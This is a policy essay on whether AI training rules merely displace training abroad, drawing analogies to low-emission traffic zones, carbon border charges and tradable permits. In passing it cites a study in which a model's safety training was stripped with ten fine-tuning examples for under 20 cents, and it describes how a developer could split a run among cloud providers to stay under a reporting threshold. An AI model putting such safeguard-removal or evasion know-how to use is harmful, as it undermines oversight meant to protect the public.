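| Harm per unit outside | Break-even leakage rate | Net change in harm at 30% leakage | Net change in harm at 100% leakage |
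|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500% | −94 | −80 |
| 1 | 100% | −70 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 67% | −55 | +50 |

These values are illustrative. The first is close to Defra's ratio for soot, which does 0.19 times as much damage per tonne in the countryside as in an inner conurbation. The second describes carbon dioxide. The third could describe AI training that moves to a country with weaker oversight, although nobody has measured how much more dangerous that would be.

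Weaker oversight abroad is not enough to make a training rule increase total harm. If 30% of the training that the rule stops at home moves abroad, each unit would have to do more than 3.3 times as much harm there as at home for total harm to rise. Anyone who argues that a rule would make the world less safe therefore needs to show that a lot of training would move, that it would become much more dangerous, or some combination of the two.

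### Harms that move with the data centre

Some of the harm from AI training happens around the data centre. *The Cloud Next Door*, a study of Northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley", describes noise, water use, strain on infrastructure, economic costs and effects on residents' health. If the data centre moves, these burdens move with it, but they may become larger or smaller. *Responsible Data Centre Siting* (Peeroo and Wolf, 2026) notes that they vary with a site's size, location, technology and energy supply. A site in a desert may disturb fewer neighbours but put more pressure on the water supply.

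A government that wants to reduce only local burdens may not mind leakage. In July 2026 New York's governor announced a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres that need 50 megawatts or more. According to *Data centres must factor noise pollution backlash into construction plans*, the pause gives state agencies time to develop rules on water, power and noise. If a developer builds in Pennsylvania instead, New Yorkers are still spared the noise. If we count only harm to New Yorkers, *h*_out is close to zero and the moratorium succeeds at almost any leakage rate, but it may achieve nothing if we also count harm to Pennsylvanians.

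Air pollution from a data centre can also cross a border. The gas turbines that power Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre, are in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee state line. Mississippi let them run without the usual permits because it classed them as temporary. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements to compare nitrogen dioxide levels around the turbines with those of the previous two years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide rose by about half relative to the surrounding area, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the United States. About two thirds of the 116,000 people living where it rose most were in Tennessee.

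Qiang and colleagues then estimated the turbines' emissions and used an air-quality model to calculate that these emissions cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, 82% of them outside Mississippi. The number of deaths is uncertain and nearly doubles if the calculation uses a more recent study of how pollution affects mortality. Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust of new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years. But if Mississippi receives only 18% of the benefit, it gains less than 30 cents for every dollar spent, so a state that considers only its own residents has little reason to require the equipment.

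The carbon dioxide from generating a data centre's electricity does the same harm wherever the site is. Moving a training run increases this harm only if the new site uses more electricity or a dirtier source. A run that moves from hydroelectric power in Norway to a grid that burns coal would make global warming worse, even if few people lived near the new site.

### Models that come back

The risks from a finished model depend less on location. A model that helps criminals break into computer networks is dangerous wherever they can use it. The developer can copy the weights to another country in hours, or keep them abroad and answer users' requests over the internet. A country that drives training away could therefore avoid the data centre's noise and water use but still face the model's risks. For those risks, *h*_out is likely to be close to *h*_in, as it is for carbon dioxide.

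Market-access rules can require a foreign company to meet safety standards before selling its model, but they work less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. These totals don't measure the number of users, because an automated system may download the same model every day, while a company may download it once and offer it to millions of customers. They also count each model under the country where its developer is headquartered, so they don't show where the downloads went.

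In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, which also found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the administration has discussed making companies disclose such use.

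Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and Alibaba is one of the companies that reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia because of the American chip restrictions. If it publishes the weights of a model trained in Malaysia, a company in California can use that model the same day. A model can therefore easily reach the country whose rule displaced its training, though this doesn't show that the model does any harm there.

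Weaker oversight is the main reason to expect *h*_out to exceed *h*_in. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Santana Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to models without offering supervised alternatives drives people from services that someone can at least partly audit to ones with minimal oversight. Some of the evidence comes from a network, broken up by American prosecutors, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case is good evidence that activity moves out of sight, but it doesn't show how much more harm each chip does afterwards.

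Open weights may also narrow the safety gap between training at home and abroad. Santana Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. If users can remove safeguards so cheaply, a carefully trained open-weight model may be nearly as dangerous as a carelessly trained one. A high *h*_in would then make weaker oversight abroad matter less. Safeguards are harder to remove from a model whose weights stay private, so oversight where it is trained matters more.

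### Compute is not harm

The formula treats every unit of activity in a place as equally harmful. This is only roughly true of traffic, as the Paris ring road shows, and much less true of AI training. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes tradable permits for training compute but warns that "compute is not harm". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly describes training compute as a limited guide to risk because it leaves out how developers distribute a model and how widely people use it.

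Much of the world's computing power has little to do with the most dangerous models. Most of it probably goes to companies and uses outside frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*. Epoch AI also estimates that even at OpenAI, most of the computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A large amount of computing power could therefore move abroad without being used to train a dangerous model, or a small amount could include the only training run that produces one.

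Suppose a rule stops ten training runs at home that would have used 10²⁶ FLOP in total. One, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have produced a dangerous model, and the other nine are harmless. If only the dangerous run moves abroad, the leakage rate is 40% but the rule has prevented none of the harm. If only the nine harmless runs move, the leakage rate is 60% and the rule has prevented all of it. Multiplying the compute that moved by an average level of harm would make the second outcome look worse than the first.

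Researchers can avoid this mistake by estimating the harm of each run separately and adding up the results. Christoph's permits would work similarly, with independent evaluations raising or lowering the number of permits a developer needs for each unit of compute. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so evaluators would have to judge a planned run by the developer's safeguards and its earlier models.

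Displacement can also reduce harm by delaying a run. If a run happens abroad a year later than it would have at home, software companies could use that year to fix flaws that the model would have exploited, and researchers could develop better safety tests. If this reduced the harm by a fifth, *h*_out would be 0.8 and the rule would prevent 20 units of harm for every 100 it displaced. If the run did the same harm despite the delay, the formula would give a net change of zero. Delaying a car journey by a year achieves much less, because the same car emits about as much exhaust a year later.

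The benefit of delaying a developer is smaller if it can rent a cluster abroad than if it has to build one. The benefit also depends on what other developers do in the meantime. The delay could increase harm if a less careful developer released a similar model first and gained customers.

### A handful of developers

Traffic studies can estimate average behaviour well because so many people drive. Suppose each of 10,000 drivers independently has a 30% chance of going round a zone, and each detour adds as much driving outside the zone as it removes inside. The leakage rate will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%. If five equally large AI developers each independently have a 30% chance of moving their training abroad, the expected leakage rate is also 30%, but the actual rate could vary widely. There is a 17% chance that none of them moves and a 16% chance that at least three do, which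 would make the leakage rate 60% or more.

Developers also watch one another, which makes it more likely that nearly all of them move or nearly none do. If one company moved abroad and released a better model than its rivals could train at home, the others would have a strong reason to follow, but they would probably stay if its new data centre opened a year late.

The number of training runs that matter is also small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that about 14 to 16 models a year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. A fixed threshold would include more models as computing power grew. By the end of 2028, an estimated 45 to 148 models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP, but many of these would be well behind the leading models.

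Developers are also far from equal in size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading American developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
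| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

These figures include inference and research as well as training, and most have wide margins of error. But suppose a rule stopped all five from training at home, and each had used the same share of its computing power for training. If only OpenAI and SpaceXAI moved their training abroad, the leakage rate would be 38%, and OpenAI would account for about three quarters of the leakage.

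The five would also differ in how easily they could move. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they could rent elsewhere when their contracts allowed. Google DeepMind's parent company has an enormous stock of its own chips. One company's decisions could matter just as much for models coming back. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 82% of downloads of Chinese open-weight models, so the effect would probably be larger if Alibaba stopped publishing weights than if all the other Chinese developers did.

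A single large city can be hard to study, even in traffic research, as Garson and colleagues found with Paris. To study cities one at a time, they used synthetic control, which compares each city with a weighted mix of cities without zones. Purchases of some older cars from outside the city fell by more than 40% in Rouen and Strasbourg, but the method gave no margins of error, because each city provides only one outcome.

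A researcher studying how a training rule had affected OpenAI would have the same problem, with only a few other companies for comparison. OpenAI's data-centre contracts, building plans and customers would predict its next move better than the average behaviour of drivers, or even of AI developers.

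## Measures that limit displacement

Cities have tried several ways to stop drivers of polluting vehicles from simply going elsewhere. Each has a rough counterpart in AI policy.

| For traffic | For AI training |
|---|---|
| Extend the zone to the whole city | Agree on common rules among many countries |
| Pay owners to scrap polluting vehicles | Pay for safety tests, or accept other countries' audits |
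| Announce the zone early and tighten it in stages | Announce training rules early and tighten them in stages |
| Hold visiting vehicles to the same standard | Set conditions for selling models trained abroad |
| Check every number plate with cameras | Make cloud companies and chip sellers check their customers |
| Auction a limited number of permits to own a car | Auction a limited number of permits to train models |

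### A wider boundary

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) began in the city centre in 2019, with stricter standards for cars and vans than the 2008 zone. It expanded in 2021 and has covered all of Greater London since 29 August 2023. Owners of most diesel cars from before September 2015 and most petrol cars from before 2006 pay £12.50 for each day they drive in it. According to the Greater London Authority's *London-wide Ultra Low Emission Zone* (2025), the zone covers 1,500 square kilometres and nine million people. Driving around it instead of across it would add about 25 kilometres, compared with 1.4 for Madrid Central by the same calculation.

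On an average day in June 2023, cameras detected about 170,000 polluting vehicles in London. That fell to 93,000 in September 2023, just after the low-emission zone expanded, and to 71,000 a year later. The share of vehicles that met the emission standard rose from 91.6% to 96.7%.

There is little sign that the traffic moved. The authority found no notable change at 48 traffic counters around the boundary. Traffic between the boundary and the M25, the motorway around London, grew slightly, in line with the rest of the city. Shoppers don't seem to have left either, though some did in Madrid. In-store spending fell by about 3.3% in London over the following year and by 3.4% in the rest of England.

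However, the counts include every kind of vehicle, and a few thousand diverted polluting vehicles would be hard to notice on a motorway that carries up to 200,000 vehicles a day. Air quality is better evidence against harmful displacement. The authority estimates that roadside nitrogen dioxide (NO2) within 5 kilometres outside the boundary was 14% lower in 2024 than it would have been without any of the ULEZ's phases.

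Estimates differ on how much the 2023 expansion improved the air. The authority, which runs the zone, estimates that the expansion reduced roadside NO2 in outer London by up to 4.8%. The University of Birmingham's *London's ULEZ cut air pollution* describes a study that corrected for the weather and found no significant effect. The same researchers found that roadside NO2 in central London fell by 19.6% within three months of the 2019 launch.

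The two estimates for 2023 may be compatible. According to the Birmingham researchers, the share of polluting vehicles fell by 11.6 percentage points in the three months after the 2019 launch but by only 3.2 points after the 2023 expansion. If NO2 fell in proportion, the expansion would have reduced it by about 5%, which is close to the official figure and small enough for a study to miss. Many drivers had also changed vehicles before the launch, so part of the benefit came earlier.

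The BBC's *Cleaner air for Londoners after Ulez* reports that opponents of the expansion argue the changes would have happened anyway, because drivers were already adapting to the inner London zone. The authority estimates that outer London's vehicles are three to four years ahead of the national fleet, but this estimate doesn't separate the effect of the expansion from that of the earlier zones. A Conservative member of the London Assembly, quoted by Auto Express, said the expansion cost £500 million and called the reduction in pollution minimal.

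For AI, a wider boundary means a coalition of countries with the same training rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that their proposals for supervising cloud computing depend on many countries adopting them, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to harmonise national rules and check that countries apply them.

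Which countries join a coalition matters more than how many join. By Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, a coalition of every country except the United States and China would cover only about 10% of the world's AI cluster performance. Adding the United States would raise that to about 85%. Even then, a country outside the coalition could attract developers by building new data centres, as Johor did beside Singapore.

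Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, but not Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, where developers might move training. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so the compact would limit displacement only if members passed laws to implement it.

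Coalitions also have a drawback, because a country that wants strict rules may have to accept weaker ones to persuade others to join. London's mayor could extend the zone over the objections of outer boroughs, but nobody has the authority to extend AI rules to an unwilling country.

### Help with compliance

London paid people to get rid of polluting vehicles. Its scrappage scheme opened in January 2023 with £110 million, and the mayor later raised the budget to £210 million. The scheme removed or upgraded 35,094 cars and 17,964 vans, according to *Mayor hails success of London-wide ULEZ scrappage scheme* (Mayor of London, 2025). *London to end scrappage scheme for older vehicles* (Carey, 2024) reported that the city had paid £186 million to almost 54,000 applicants by August 2024. The average payment was about £3,400.

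Applicants generally had to scrap the vehicle, so they couldn't sell it to somebody outside London, as happened with old diesels from French cities. The exceptions were vehicles that businesses or charities upgraded and 684 that owners donated for humanitarian work in Ukraine, where they presumably still pollute. In a survey, 29% of those who gave up a car or motorcycle did not spend the grant on a replacement.

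The scheme saves only about 160 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, less than 5% of the saving the city attributes to all phases of the ULEZ in 2024. Some recipients would have replaced their vehicles without the money, so the actual saving is probably smaller. The Clean Cities Campaign found in *Mayor’s £100 million ULEZ scrappage scheme fails to fuel electric van surge* (2024) that only 372 of 16,579 approved van applications, about 2%, led to an electric van, the cleanest option.

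The scheme may have mattered more for fairness and public acceptance. The city at first limited car grants to people who were disabled or on low incomes, then opened them to all Londoners. Carey reports that more than half of the applications for cars and motorcycles failed. The Mayor of London's *EIR* (2025), a reply to a request for information, reports that 37% of survey respondents thought their grant was not reasonable. According to the same reply, the expansion is expected to bring in no net revenue within a few years, as fewer drivers pay the charge. A city therefore can't rely on that income to fund such grants for long.

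A government could similarly pay for the safety tests it requires of AI developers. At The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million per model, paying in full for 16 leading models a year would cost about €22 million, far less than London spent on old vehicles. But the subsidy would hardly affect where developers train, because complying costs them little compared with a delay.

A single day's delay can cost a developer more than the tests do. Public money would therefore help the developer more if it were spent on hiring enough testers to finish a week earlier than if it covered the whole cost of the tests.

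Countries could also save time by accepting one another's audits. Christoph suggests that coalitions do this, and that richer countries help others build their own audit capacity. Developers might then look for the most lenient auditor in the coalition, whose approval would count in every member country. Members would need to check one another's auditors and be able to reject bad audits.

Giving public money to some of the richest companies in the world is also hard to justify. A government could limit its help to small developers, as London first limited its grants, but large developers do most of the training that a rule is meant to cover. It could instead require any developer that uses the public testing service to apply the same tests to models it trains abroad, much as London required grant recipients to scrap their old vehicles.

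### Early notice and stages

The mayor of London began consulting on the expansion in May 2022 and confirmed it that November, nine months before it took effect. Many drivers changed vehicles during this time, just as French buyers adapted before their zones opened.

Notice affects AI developers differently if a rule depends on where they train, because it can give them time to move training abroad. A new data centre can take about two years to build, so a developer with three years' notice could have one running abroad before the rule applied at home. Nine months would be too short to build one, but the developer might still rent a cluster abroad, as Chinese companies tried to do before the United States introduced its rule on remote access.

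Short notice also causes problems. Developers need time to hire testers, write procedures and change plans for runs they have already booked. If a rule exempts runs that have already started, developers may also rush to start large ones before the deadline. The U.S. Senate bill to pause data-centre building would avoid such a rush by applying on the day it became law, even to projects under construction. But the bill has been public since Senator Sanders announced it in March 2026. Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

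Belfield favours introducing regulation in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need permission before starting. Officials could learn from the early stages before imposing anything burdensome. However, a developer choosing a site for the next 12 years would consider the last stage as well as the first, and might build elsewhere in 2027 if it expected to need permission in 2030.

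Governments can avoid much of this displacement by basing duties on who sells a model and where, as the EU's AI Act does. Developers then gain nothing by building data centres abroad before the rules take effect. If a rule has to depend on where training happens, the government could announce inexpensive duties early but give less notice of a ban than it takes to build a data centre.

### Rules at the border

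A low-emission zone applies to visitors as well as residents. A plumber who moves their business to Kent and registers a polluting van there still has to pay to drive it to jobs in London. Climate policy needed a similar rule for imported goods such as steel to limit carbon leakage.

The EU's answer is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which has applied in full since January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to the EU's own emission permits, but can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. For example, if making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU price is €75 a tonne of carbon dioxide and the foreign producer has already paid €10 a tonne, the full charge is 2 × (€75 − €10) = €130.

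The EU's carbon border charge started small and is rising in steps until 2034, while the EU withdraws the free permits that had protected its own producers. Importers buy the first certificates in 2027 for goods they brought in during 2026, so nobody can yet measure how much leakage the charge prevents.

A border charge also leaves gaps. European steelmakers still pay the carbon price on steel they sell in Asia, while their competitors there may not. A manufacturer could move abroad, make car parts from untaxed steel and sell them in Europe, unless the EU extended the charge to car parts.

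A country could limit the displacement of AI training with a market-access rule that requires models trained abroad to meet the domestic safety standard. Such a rule suits AI better than a border charge like those on carbon-intensive imports, because officials can estimate the carbon dioxide emitted in making a tonne of steel but have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is.

Inspectors would still need to know how a foreign developer had trained its model. When an importer lacks reliable emissions data, the EU can apply a default value, which is usually high enough to encourage the producer to supply actual figures. An AI regulator could likewise treat an undocumented model as high-risk until the developer provided evidence.

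Like the EU's AI Act, a market-access rule of this kind would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, and open weights would be hard to control. A company could also keep a model abroad and sell only the software the model writes.

Other countries may retaliate. Russia challenged the carbon border charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A small country that barred American models would deny them to its residents and might therefore also lose access to American chips.

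### Duties on suppliers

London enforces its zone with about 3,900 number-plate cameras. In September 2024 they detected about 2.1 million vehicles on an average day, of which 71,000, or about one in 30, failed the emissions standard. Cameras make a rule much harder to ignore than Germany's stickers do, but they mostly record people who have complied.

Cloud companies could do a similar job for AI. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records of large customers, verify their identities, and refuse computing power to anyone breaking the rules. Banks already have comparable duties to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 had begun to introduce such checks for foreign customers before President Trump revoked it.

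A cloud company can tell from its billing records how many chips a customer rents and for how long, without reading the customer's files. How the chips use power and exchange data can help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies could probably identify a large training run and estimate its size. But without access to the customer's code and data, they couldn't tell which data the customer used or whether it ran a required safety test.

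A developer could try to hide a training run by splitting it among several providers. If the rule applied above 10²⁶ FLOP, three providers could each supply 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and none would see a run over the limit. Somebody would have to combine the providers' records to detect the run, and would then have a detailed view of the whole industry's plans. Checking only very large customers would protect everybody else's privacy, and far fewer people would be observed than on London's roads.

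These duties would also give the cloud companies more power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models and rent computers to rival developers. If one of them had to decide whether a competitor's training run was legal, it could delay the run or copy what it learned from it. Foreign customers, especially governments, might choose other providers for fear that their data would reach the US government.

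Congress has considered controls on cloud access to keep American chips from Chinese companies. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would require foreign entities to get an export licence before using controlled technology through a cloud service (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version a month earlier (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). In August 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill in the Senate's banking committee.

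The Commerce Department then issued an interim rule on 16 November, without waiting for the Senate. The rule limits remote access to advanced AI chips "from certain countries", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A law would be more durable, because a later administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal an act.

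The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, a provider could stay silent to keep a profitable customer.

These measures restrict foreigners who want to use American chips, so they would not stop an American developer from avoiding an American training rule by renting a cluster in Malaysia. To reach American developers abroad, the United States could attach conditions to chip sales, for example by allowing a Malaysian data centre to buy chips only if it reported every large training run.

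Belfield goes further with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only if the international agency had certified its AI rules. He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The Senate's data-centre bill contains a strict version of this idea. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training or use of AI, to any country without laws comparable to those it would require Congress to pass. Those laws would go well beyond safety, requiring the government to approve AI products before release, share AI wealth with the public, refuse subsidies for new data centres and ensure that these centres create union jobs. Hardly any country has all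 of these laws, so the bill would stop most exports of AI chips.

That would make it very hard to replace American data centres with new ones abroad, though chips already overseas would stay there. It would also cost American chip companies most of their foreign sales and encourage other countries to make their own chips. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Most lawmakers in both parties oppose the moratorium.

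China has shown that it can retaliate against export controls. In October 2025 it announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, metals required for many electronics and weapons, shortly after the United States extended its controls to more Chinese companies. Each government suspended its measure the following month.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining export controls with a global register of chips, checks on buyers and limits on production. They also propose building limits into the chips so that a large cluster could not complete a banned run wherever it was located. They acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready. Whoever controlled a system able to stop any large training run would also have enormous power, and could use it against a commercial or political rival as easily as against a dangerous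 project.

### Tradable permits

Singapore limits the number of cars on its roads by auctioning permits. Since 1990, anyone buying a car has needed a permit, which is normally valid for ten years and has at times cost more than S$100,000. Residents can't avoid this cost by buying a car in Johor, Malaysia, because Singapore bars them from driving foreign-registered cars in the country.

Christoph proposes a similar cap for large training runs. A regulator would set the total compute for a period and auction permits, which developers could trade. Safer developers would need fewer permits for the same run. If each permit covered 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $100,000, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would normally need 100 permits. A developer with strong safeguards might need 80, costing $8 million, while one with weak safeguards might need 150, costing $15 million. The $7 million difference would easily pay for the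 $1.6 million of testing and documentation estimated earlier.

At that price, permits alone would give developers little reason to leave, since an extra week of setting up machines abroad could cost $46 million. But a tighter cap would raise the price. At $500,000 a permit, the developer with weak safeguards would pay $75 million, and moving the run abroad would start to look attractive.

Nobody has tried compute permits, so the evidence comes from carbon markets. Christoph notes that emissions covered by the EU's scheme have fallen by about 47% since 2005, even though the EU issued too many permits at first and their price collapsed. Government subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to the fall, as did the 2008 recession, which reduced industrial output.

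Carbon markets often give companies free permits to discourage them from moving. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, who want permits to make AI more energy-efficient, describe two methods. A regulator can give each company a fixed share of its past emissions, or it can link permits to current production:

free permits = output × permitted emissions per unit × an adjustment for the company.

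If free permits are tied to current production, a steelmaker that moves half its production abroad loses half its free permits, which gives it a reason to stay. But tying AI permits to current training would defeat their safety purpose, because a developer that trained more would automatically be allowed to train more.

Bornstein and Bedi also warn that a simple tax on data centres' electricity would encourage companies to relocate. Under the proposed tax they discuss, of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre running at 100 megawatts all year would pay about $46 million, or roughly 2% of the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a new one. That seems too little to make companies abandon an existing data centre, though it could influence their choice between two similar sites for a new one.

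If some countries stay outside a permit scheme, moving a training run to one of them can raise the world total, because another developer can use the permits freed by the move. Suppose member countries would use 100 units of compute for training without a cap, and other countries would use 20. The members set a cap of 80, so the world total falls from 120 to 100. A developer then moves a 10-unit run to a country outside the scheme and sells its permits to another developer. The members still use 80 units, but the other countries now use 30. The world total rises to 110, which cancels half of the members' 20-unit cut, so the leakage rate is 50%.

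The regulator could cancel the 10 permits, but it would have to know that the run had moved rather than ended. It could also require permits for every model sold in the member countries, wherever the developer trained it. This would remove the reason to move for developers that need those customers, though the rule would be hard to enforce against open-weight models.

Permits could also strengthen the largest developers. With only a handful of serious buyers, one company could acquire extra permits to keep them from a smaller rival. Limiting how many each developer can hold and making unused permits expire would help. Christoph adds that governments could misuse the monitoring to spy on private research.
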